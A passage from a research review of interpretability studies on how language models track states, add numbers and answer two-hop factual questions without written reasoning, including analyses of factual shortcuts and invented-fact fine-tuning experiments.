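In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated which method each network had learned for tracking reshufflings of three or five objects, which Liu and colleagues hadn't tried to establish for their own networks. Li's team mostly used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and trained it to give the arrangement after every step of a 100-step sequence. Before looking inside the models, they worked out what patching and probes should show for several possible methods, including step-by-step simulation. They found no sign of that method, and across architectures and sizes, the models learned one of two others.

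Some models use the pairing method, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. Each layer covers a stretch of the sequence roughly twice as long as the previous layer does, so probes can recover the results of short sequences from early layers and those of longer sequences from later layers.

The other method begins with parity. Any reshuffling can be built from swaps, and for a given reshuffling the number of swaps is either always odd or always even. The eight swaps in the cup example make an even reshuffling, so the final list must be 123, 231 or 312. Parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. Models that use this method have early attention heads that attend almost exclusively to the odd reshufflings. In a model for three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the right arrangement a probability of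 one third, which is what parity alone allows. Later layers identify the arrangement by a process that resembles pairing.

The parity method is weaker because of its second stage, which Li and colleagues suspect relies partly on memorised patterns. Parity itself is a reliable cue. Both kinds of model were near perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though the pairing models generally failed at greater lengths. At lengths where the parity models predicted the wrong arrangement, its parity was still right.

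In a small follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on three objects, starting with short sequences and moving to longer ones. After training on 25 steps, all five were perfect at that length. The two that learned pairing could also handle 50 steps without further training, but the three that learned the parity method could not.

Which method a model learns depends partly on chance, since runs that differed only in the order of the training data sometimes learned different methods. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn pairing if they started from pretrained weights and the parity method if they started from random ones. Their size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also push a model towards the parity method by first training it to predict parity alone.

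Even the pairing models failed not far beyond 100 steps, probably because they had learned which positions to combine only for the distances that occurred in training. Lack of depth is an unlikely reason, because 200 steps need only one more round than 100.

Newer experiments confirm that ordinary transformers perform poorly on long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems into four levels, which correspond to operations on variables in a program: setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, changing it by reference to itself (as in x = x + 5), and setting it from another variable, as in a swap. Transformers trained directly on these problems didn't generalise to longer sequences even at the easiest level, and at the hardest level they failed at the training lengths too. Liu and colleagues did get transformers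 to learn reshufflings of five objects, but they reported the best of 20 runs. Li and colleagues usually started from pretrained weights.

The same benchmark was run on frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder levels their accuracy fell as the sequences grew, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. These scores don't by themselves show how well the models track states without CoT.

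Changing the architecture can greatly improve accuracy. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary transformer gave the right final arrangement of five objects after 256 swaps in 0.85% of cases, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. A version with recurrence was right in 97.3% of cases. At 512 swaps, the recurrent version's average accuracy fell to 56%, and results varied widely between runs.

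### Adding and subtracting by many small rules

A calculation such as 226 − 68 has no long sequence of states to follow, but we can still ask whether a model uses a general method or shortcuts. People usually work through the digits from right to left, carrying or borrowing where needed. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar procedure in Llama 3 8B and three other language models. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce 158 in a single forward pass.

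Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, the MLPs at that position build up the answer. They need only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, to do this. Each neuron is a single MLP unit that raises the scores of certain tokens when active.

Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result has a certain digit in a certain place, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. No single pattern identifies the answer, but many neurons raise the score of 158, so it ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

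They tested the account by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and generally by less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't.

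Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right when both numbers are at most 300. On average, more neurons are relevant to the problems it gets wrong than to those it gets right, so the errors don't come from a shortage of rules. But together those neurons support the right answer slightly less. Some don't respond when their rule applies, and others only weakly favour the right token.

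Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither use a robust algorithm nor memorise whole problems. The evidence that they use many small rules is strong, but a collection of such rules could be as exact as written subtraction if every rule worked perfectly. Suppose one rule places a result between 150 and 180, another gives its last digit as 8, and a third gives its remainder after division by 3 as 2. Only 158 fits all three. The models' errors show that the rules don't work perfectly, but they are weaker evidence about generalisation, because the tests used only numbers within the range that the researchers had analysed.

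### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, added two numbers. They built an approximate copy of the model with MLPs made of more interpretable units, called features. They traced which features led to the answer, then checked the main connections by changing those features in the original model.

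For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

This method needs no carrying. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the two paths together give the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. In this example it is off by 3. A worse estimate could produce an answer wrong by exactly ten. With larger numbers, the estimate would still have to be off by less than 5, or the network would need another path for the tens digit.

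When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the reply was wrong about the model's method. They explain this by saying that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of how it got an answer can therefore accurately describe how people do the sum without showing what happened inside the network.

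The feature for 6 and 9 also helps predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to add 36 to a year near the journal's founding to get 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 that would normally promote the answer "9" instead supply the 9 for the multiplication. The model therefore reuses memorised table entries in problems that look very different, and as intermediate steps.

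Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these pictures are incomplete. But other work supports their picture of addition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum in Llama 3.1 8B, and notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified the same kinds of neurons.

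### Many rules or one mechanism

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a more orderly process, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a procedure called the Clock algorithm. The idea is that the positions of several dials can represent a number. A dial with ten positions shows the last digit, and a dial with two shows whether the number is odd or even. Adding another number turns each dial by the appropriate amount.

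In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, and then converts 14 into February, rather than working directly on a twelve-month cycle. When the researchers transferred the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" to a different question about months, the model tended to answer February. Transfers in the other direction tended to produce 14.

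Just 28 neurons in layer 18 are central to these additions, whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. They fall into groups that correspond to dials with 2, 5, 10 or more positions. Rules such as "the result is even" and "the result ends in 4" may be readings from the same small set of dials, though they look unrelated when someone examines one neuron at a time.

After a transfer that should have produced 14, the model sometimes answered 114. This error fits this account, because dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions each give the same reading for 14 and 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in questions about months because those questions never require them.

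Their experiments also separate the two steps. The model gets 82% of the month questions right when the interval is at most a year, and most of its errors occur when the answer passes the end of the year. Transfers showed that it had found the correct sum in 63% of the month questions it got wrong. For twenty months after October, for example, it can compute 30 and then fail to turn 30 into June. So Llama computes and uses an intermediate value without writing anything, and many of its errors come from converting that value into a month.

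*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favours the explanation that models compare quantities using separate rules of thumb for numbers and units, but allows that the same model may also contain an exact computation. What a model learns also depends on its training data and how that data is formatted. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained on multiplication learned to represent the carry when a space came before each digit of the answer. According to the paper, this does not conflict with Nikankin and colleagues' results, because nothing in the training data of large language models forces them to learn systematic carrying.

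### When a parallel method is exact

Whether a parallel method is exact or brittle depends largely on what it computes instead of the skipped steps, and on whether training covered every value that this quantity can take. Liu and colleagues attribute the light-switch failures to the network's reliance on a count, because some counts are rare or absent in training.

Pairing avoids this problem. Combining two reshufflings of three objects always gives one of the same six lists, however long the sequence is. For five objects there are 120 lists and 14,400 ordered pairs of lists, few enough for every pair to appear many times in training. An equally safe method for the light switch is to combine neighbouring stretches by recording only whether each contains an odd or even number of presses, which leaves four cases to learn. The same task can therefore have both an exact parallel method and a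 brittle one, and both can score above 99% on familiar sequences.

Even with a safe set of intermediate values, the network has to find the right ones to combine. Attention that has learned to look back 64 positions may not work at 128, which would explain why even the pairing models eventually failed. For addition, the separate clues have to leave only one candidate, and the network has to score that candidate clearly above the others. Claude's two paths achieve this for 36 + 59 because the estimate is close enough. The rules in Llama 3 usually achieve it too, but sometimes their combined support for the right answer is too weak.

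Proofs that a transformer can represent an exact method don't show whether training will find it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives the example of two tasks that look very similar, recognising strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and recognising strings made of "ab" and "aabb". Trained transformers generalise to longer strings much better on one task than on the other, and earlier theories of what transformers can represent don't explain why.

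## Two-step questions about real people and places

A model can skip steps in a sum or a shuffle because the steps follow rules that let a network combine them before applying them, but facts about people and places follow no such rules. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without first finding the year, 1984, a model needs a direct link between Johansson and the United States. It needs another link for every other person in a question of this kind.

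Training text contains many of these links. A language model learns to predict the next token, and a page about Johansson is likely to mention the United States somewhere. Raising the score of "United States" after her name improves those predictions, whatever the page is about. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it a factual shortcut when a model answers a multi-hop question from such an association, which it learns from the co-occurrence of the head entity and the answer in the same text.

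### Early evidence

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities. The models often failed even when they could answer each hop as a separate question. Press and colleagues defined the "compositionality gap" as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found the same gap in newer models. They used four tasks, including naming the capital of the country where a park lies and giving the birth year of a book's author. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for the company's o4-mini, which reasons in text before it answers.

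The gap measures failures but doesn't show how the models get the other questions right. According to Yang and colleagues, Kang and Choi showed in 2023 that frequent co-occurrence can lead a model to prefer a common word to the correct answer, even when the question involves only one fact. In February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside LLaMA-2 models. According to Pan and colleagues, the models reliably recalled it but often failed to apply it to the second hop.

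Ju and colleagues studied knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact inside a trained model. Multi-hop answers that depend on the fact should then change too, but a direct link between the entity the question starts from (the head entity) and the old answer can leave them unchanged. For example, after someone's birth year is corrected, the model may still name the wrong host for the Olympics held that year. The researchers attributed about 20% of the failures of such edits in GPT-J and LLaMA-2 to shortcuts. In those cases, the head entity and the answer also tended to co-occur more often.

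Ju and colleagues took 3,000 questions of two to four hops from the MQuAKE benchmark and searched Wikipedia for each question's final answer and the entity it starts from. In more than two-thirds of the questions, the two appeared together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, so a model hardly needs to identify Twitter's chief executive to name that person's country of citizenship. A model asked for the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country has no such association to rely on, because "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never appeared together.

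Ju and colleagues also identified the neurons that matter most to GPT-J's answers. If the model answers a multi-hop question by looking up each fact, the neurons that matter for the single facts should also matter for the multi-hop question. The overlap was 3.4% for questions with little or no co-occurrence and 2.9% for the others. Shortcuts would be expected to produce a difference in this direction, but it is small, and both overlaps are tiny. In a more convincing experiment, they erased the neurons associated with shortcuts, and far fewer edits then failed because of shortcuts.

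### A dataset without the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset to measure how well models answer two-hop questions when co-occurrence can't help them. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and paired them through a shared country, city, university or year. A typical question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. They looked for well-known facts that writers seldom combine.

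Yang and colleagues first dropped questions that had another easy route to the answer. If an event's host country is also the person's birth country, nationality alone gives the right answer. This rule excludes their own example about Johansson. A name can also reveal the country, as "University of Washington" does. They asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either guessed right. Natalie Portman's name, for example, doesn't reveal that she was born in Israel. About 100,000 questions remained.

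Yang and colleagues then tested for co-occurrence by searching six public training corpora, which together hold about 4.8 billion different documents. They dropped a question if any name for the head entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer. About 32,000 questions passed. Most of these had a year as the bridge, so the researchers removed many of those, leaving 7,232 in the final dataset.

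Two more checks depend on the model under test. Yang and colleagues repeat each question with the person or place removed, so that it asks, for example, which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an unnamed person was born. If a model answers both versions correctly, they exclude the question, because the model may be guessing a popular answer. Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B, for instance, correctly named Albert Einstein as the physics laureate of 1921, the birth year of Turid Balke, but it also named Einstein when the question specified no year. The researchers also exclude a question if the model writes the bridge entity before the answer, because that is explicit reasoning.

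### Counting the successes

The score is called latent composability:

latent composability = (questions with both single facts and the two-hop answer right) / (questions with both single facts right)

The excluded questions are left out of both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. Suppose a model knows both facts for 120 out of 200 questions. It answers 15 of the 120 correctly even with the person removed, and in another 5 it writes the year first and then the right answer. Those 20 are excluded. If the model answers 8 of the remaining 100 correctly, its latent composability is 8%. If the 20 excluded questions had been counted, its score would have been 28 out of 120, or 23%.

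Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier; frontier models of 2026 do much better on questions of this kind. The two best performers scored as follows:

| Latent composability | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge, while only 166 have a country. Claude would have scored about 45% on a dataset with equal numbers of year and country questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the overall score depends on the mix of questions, and they recommend separate scores for each type.

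The country questions also cover little ground. Of the 166, 138 are about universities and 123 ask for a national anthem. So the scores of over 80% mostly show that the models can name the anthem of the country where a university is, which is much narrower than a general ability to chain facts through countries.

Nobody knows why years are so much harder. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often, so models get more training in using a country as a bridge. Another possibility is that the model has a university's country available early and in a usable form. The country affects much of what people write about the university, including the language, the cities and the names of its staff, while a person's birth year usually appears as a single detail.

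Ignorance of the facts can't explain the low scores, since the measure counts only questions for which the model knows both facts. With CoT, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and scores no longer varied much with the type of bridge. Models almost never got a question right without CoT and wrong with it. In 96% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with CoT, it had written the wrong bridge entity. Instructing Claude to work out the birth year internally and use it didn't help, as it scored 6.1%.

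Without written reasoning, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. On questions where both models knew the facts, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The advantage of larger models was much greater when the models wrote out their reasoning.

### How much the shortcuts add

For comparison, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but without the filters, and scored it without excluding guesses or answers that came after written reasoning. Averaged over models, the scores were about three times as high. Pan and colleagues conclude that "much of the perceived reasoning capability is illusory".

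That is probably too strong, because several things changed at once. The higher scores include help from co-occurrence, lucky guesses and some explicit reasoning, and the comparison doesn't separate them. Removing co-occurring pairs may also have left less famous people and places, since a celebrity appears in more documents than an obscure university and so is more likely to share one with the answer. A model can know a fact about an obscure person well enough to state it, but still retrieve it too weakly or too late to use it in a second step. Some of the drop could come from this instead of from the loss of shortcuts.

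The comparison does show that unfiltered tests can be badly misleading. Yang and colleagues checked Press and colleagues' celebrity questions against Dolma, a public training corpus, and found that the celebrity and the answer appeared together for 85% of them. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, but only 21% for questions asking for the country's name in Urdu. A high score on the capital questions could come entirely from direct links between celebrity and answer, though the counts can't show whether it did.

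### Public text and closed training data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training data of their main models, so a search of public corpora can't prove that no training document mentions both a head entity and an answer. The training data may include licensed books or text generated from a database like Wikidata. Yang and colleagues also matched names from the English version of Wikidata, so their search could miss a document in another language that mentions both.

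To see how much this matters, the researchers dropped every country question whose head entity and answer appeared together in Google Search, which indexes roughly 400 billion documents. Only five models still had at least 30 questions to score. Their latent composability fell by an average of 3% of its value, for instance from 80% to about 78%. If hidden co-occurrence explained the high scores, searching so many more documents should have lowered them more. But the samples were small, and Google doesn't index everything that a company can buy or generate.

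Doubt about the training data mainly affects the high scores. The low scores on year questions are much more reliable, because undetected co-occurrence can only help a model and so can't explain a score of 6%.

One part of the study avoids this problem by using OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers released every training sequence in order, along with hundreds of intermediate versions of the model. Yang and colleagues could therefore select questions whose head entity and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 of these questions, the model could recall both facts at some stage and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and for 12 of the 13 it learned the two facts first. This is good evidence that a model can combine facts that were never combined in its training data, although this 7-billion-parameter model did so for only 12%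 of the 110 questions.

Even a perfect search for documents that mention both the head entity and the answer would miss some indirect links. Qwen 2 72B correctly named "Nokor Reach" as the anthem of the country of the Royal University of Law and Economics, which is in Cambodia. A model might link the university to Phnom Penh and Phnom Penh to the anthem without ever representing Cambodia, even if no document mentioned both the university and the anthem. Newer models are harder to test because any unprotected copy of SOCRATES on the web puts each head entity right beside its answer. Some researchers avoid these problems by teaching models invented facts.

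Researchers can also look for the shortcut in the model's behaviour, which requires no access to training data. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used questions such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped a question if the model gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is", which suggests a popular guess, or to "The spouse of Imagine is", which suggests a direct link between the song and Ono. The second check targets links between the head entity and the answer, although Yang and colleagues say that this earlier work overlooked them. The check can still miss such links, because a song has no spouse and the odd wording may lead the model to give a different answer, even if the link helps it with the full question.

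### Finding the bridge inside the model

Biran and colleagues then examined six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to describe one of its own hidden states in words. The researchers paste a state from the original question into a different prompt, which lists names followed by short descriptions. If the model continues the list with "John Lennon" and a description of him, the state encoded Lennon. Patchscopes can work in early layers where the logit lens finds nothing.

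Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at that token at layer 8 on average, and the answer first appeared at the end of the question around layer 17. In the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, the averages were 27 and 31. Two successive lookups would produce this order.

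Blocking attention from the song's position to the end of the question, in a window of seven layers, often changed the model's output. This shows that important information travels along that route, but the information may not be Lennon's identity, because a direct link from the song to Ono would depend on the same route.

Patchscopes also found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of the questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. For LLaMA 3 8B, the rate was 46% for both right and wrong answers. Biran and colleagues suspected that in these failures the bridge often appears too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. In LLaMA 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. Four of the six models showed a delay like this, but in the other two the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

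To test the idea, the researchers developed "back-patching". They ran a question, saved the state from a later layer, and ran the question again with that state inserted into an earlier layer at the same position. This let the layers in between process the state again. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

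One would expect this result if the models were following the right steps but running out of layers. If they were relying on a surface cue, there would be no obvious reason for a second pass through the same layers to produce the right answer. However, the percentages are probably too high, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections could be luck. The researchers note that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

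Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B and found the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Latent composability was also higher for countries than for years. The experiment compared types of bridge entity, not questions with and without shortcuts, although Pan and colleagues describe it as showing that models bypass the bridge on questions prone to shortcuts.

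### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". This question would not have passed the SOCRATES filters, because many documents mention both cities. They traced the connections between the model's features, as they did for addition, and looked for all the routes to the answer instead of trying to rule out a direct link.

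In one two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The researchers then tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote the name of a capital, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital.

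Lindsey and colleagues also swapped Texas for California. They identified the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Patching in the whole hidden state from the Oakland prompt could have carried over the finished answer. They reduced this risk by transferring only the features they had labelled as California, not the separate ones that promote "Sacramento". The swap is therefore strong evidence that later parts of the network use the US state to find its capital.

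The traces also contain direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues say that two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning in this example. This is the mixture of pathways that Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expected. Anthropic's account for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes only the two-step route and says that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

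Nobody has measured how much each route contributes. The interventions can't be used to measure this, because the researchers suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, well outside their normal range, and sometimes needed stronger injections to change the answer. Both routes give the same answer for Dallas, so either could be enough. Researchers could test which route dominates by asking about a city that often appears in text alongside another state's capital, since the two routes would then give different answers.

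### Answers that appear before the bridge

Both of these studies describe models that find the bridge first and the answer later. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute this as a general account. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with questions of up to four hops from MQuAKE. They analysed questions for which the model got both the full question and every single fact right. For Llama, the average layers of first appearance were:

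| Number of hops | First bridge entity, at the subject of the question | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears well before the answer, as Biran and colleagues found, but on four-hop questions the answer appears first. Liu and colleagues also find that the bridge comes first on two-hop questions, so they object to assuming that this order holds for longer chains. GPT-J's averages are less clear. On four-hop questions, its first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 and its answer at layer 9.5, though these averages come from only 42 questions.

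Llama can hardly complete four lookups in a row within four layers, so it must reach the early answer another way. Liu and colleagues propose that the words of the question make likely answers available before the model has found the intermediate entities. They call this an "intuition-like" signal. Later attention layers then select from everything the model has recalled, either this way or by following the hops.

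The early answer could well come from the factual shortcut. The questions are from the benchmark in which Ju and colleagues found co-occurrence in more than two-thirds of the cases they examined. A model that links Twitter directly to the United States could reach that answer after a few layers. The early answer could also be noise, since Patchscopes can produce stray names from early states. However, the inversion in Llama's four-hop questions remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious outputs.

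To test whether the early signal affects the final answer, the researchers replaced early states near the end of the question with corrupted ones. In GPT-J, this lowered the probability of the right answer more than the same change at the subject did, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama, the better model, it had much less effect than the same change at the subject. So the answer can be visible early in Llama without contributing much to its final output.

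Khandelwal and Pavlick found that even two-step questions aren't all processed in the same order. They applied the logit lens to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model was asked for the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, even when the year was right. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). A second reading method and an intervention gave similar results, so the missing directors are probably not just due to a limitation of the logit lens.

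A missing bridge was much more closely related to how well a single translation (a constant shift) could map the model's embedding of the input directly to the answer's representation in the unembedding step (r² = 0.65). This suggests that the model handles some two-step relations as if they were a single step. But Khandelwal and Pavlick measured fit by how closely the translation's output pointed in the direction of the correct answer, so a good fit doesn't necessarily mean that the translation finds that answer. If the model represents most years in similar ways, a translation from films to years could score well by producing an output close to many years, even if it didn't identify the right one.

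## Combining two invented facts learned in fine-tuning

Researchers can invent facts so that a model's earlier training text cannot have mentioned them together. If nobody has written about Russ, his spouse Hay or the city where Hay was born, no earlier text can link Russ to that city. The researchers then teach the model these facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. They control which facts appear together in those examples.

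Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, invented 693 chains of this kind:

Russ → **Hay** → Showing

In one invented chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning and once without. The researchers included these complete examples to encourage the model to learn a general way of combining facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data contained only the two single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of every question and answer, the training set came to 68,580 examples.

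### Two facts in separate documents

In their main experiment, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on invented facts, with each fact in its own training document. All four models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance, which is close to zero with so many possible cities.

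A model might slightly favour the right city without ranking it first, and accuracy would miss this. The researchers therefore also measured the loss on the right answer, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If a model raised the right city from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, its loss would fall from 5.3 to 3.9. For Llama and Qwen, the two models that allow this measurement, the loss on the right cities was almost the same as the loss on cities shuffled between questions. Learning who Russ's spouse was and where that spouse was born did not detectably raise the probability that the models gave to the right city.

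This is a failure to combine facts the model has stored separately. It doesn't show that the model relied on a surface cue, because no cue in the experiment would lead to the right city. The only shortcut is memorising the answers for the 450 complete chains, which would lower the training loss without helping with the other 243. The researchers acknowledge that their mix of examples may have put too little pressure on the models to learn anything more general. But Llama also stayed at chance when they left out the two-hop examples.

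Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the models stored the second fact in layers too early to use the result of the first lookup. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order by luck, so the wrong order alone can't explain a score of zero. The researchers also forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

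In another attempt, the researchers added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 whenever it read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the chains in its training data but not for new ones. They also point out that the objective did not train later layers to use the bridge entity.

### Two facts in one document or one prompt

Llama did answer some of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss was better than chance, when both facts appeared in the same training document, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing."

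Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that training on such a document can create a direct link from Russ to the city. In effect, they deliberately recreate the factual shortcut in this experiment.

The researchers also put other material between the two facts. Remarks about Russ's and Hay's heights and their climbing trips made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance. Facts about ten other couples reduced accuracy to chance, while the loss remained slightly better than chance. These results don't rule out a direct link between Russ and the birthplace, because a document about four couples mentions four birthplaces, and a model that associates Russ with all of them could pick the right one a quarter of the time.

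In a third condition, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and put the facts into the prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. Llama again got some answers right without CoT. Attention can find both facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall them. The result is evidence that the model can link two statements in its prompt, but not that it can link facts stored in its weights.

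### One invented fact and one real fact

The most informative condition appears only in the revised paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts for the first hop only, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. For the second hop, they relied on facts the model already knew, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala. They made 17 datasets with about 20 invented facts each and asked 63 types of two-hop question.

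The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without CoT. If it knew the second fact for nearly all the questions it got right, it combined about three in ten of the pairs in which it knew both facts. Some right answers might be popular guesses, but guessing alone wouldn't explain why the loss was well below the loss on answers shuffled between questions of the same kind.

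The researchers' claim that shortcuts can't explain above-chance results here is slightly too strong. Their invented facts include country of birth, with Finland as an example, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could guess Finland from a name like that, and so its capital, without using the fact it was taught. But a name doesn't reveal a favourite programming language. For those questions, the model has to get from Nadia to Scala and then from Scala to its creator, Odersky, although no document has ever mentioned Nadia and Odersky together.

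One clear success of this kind refutes the claim that models can't combine separately learned facts at all. It doesn't show that they do so reliably, and accuracy varied a lot with the type of question. The invented fact was also always used for the first hop, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can use a fine-tuned fact for the second.

This result changed the paper's conclusion. The November 2024 version argued that models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning" and suggested that the limitation might be fundamental. It relied on the invented facts and on nine large models that, without CoT, got no questions right in more than half of the real-world question categories. The revised version tests 19 models on real facts and still finds large gaps, but it calls language models "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". It also warns that failures in artificial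 experiments can be misleading, as can successes that come from co-occurrence in training text.

### How fine-tuning stores a fact

Balesni and colleagues suggest that Llama can use Scala as a bridge but not Hay because a bridge entity has two roles. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. In a two-hop question, the output of the first lookup has to serve as the input to the second, and the two representations may not match. CoT avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

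Scala appears often in ordinary text, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, so the model may already have a representation that works in both roles. Hay appears in only two invented facts. The name itself may also interfere, since the researchers chose single-token names, many of which are common words with other meanings. They don't claim to have explained the difference. In their early trials, learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing didn't account for it.

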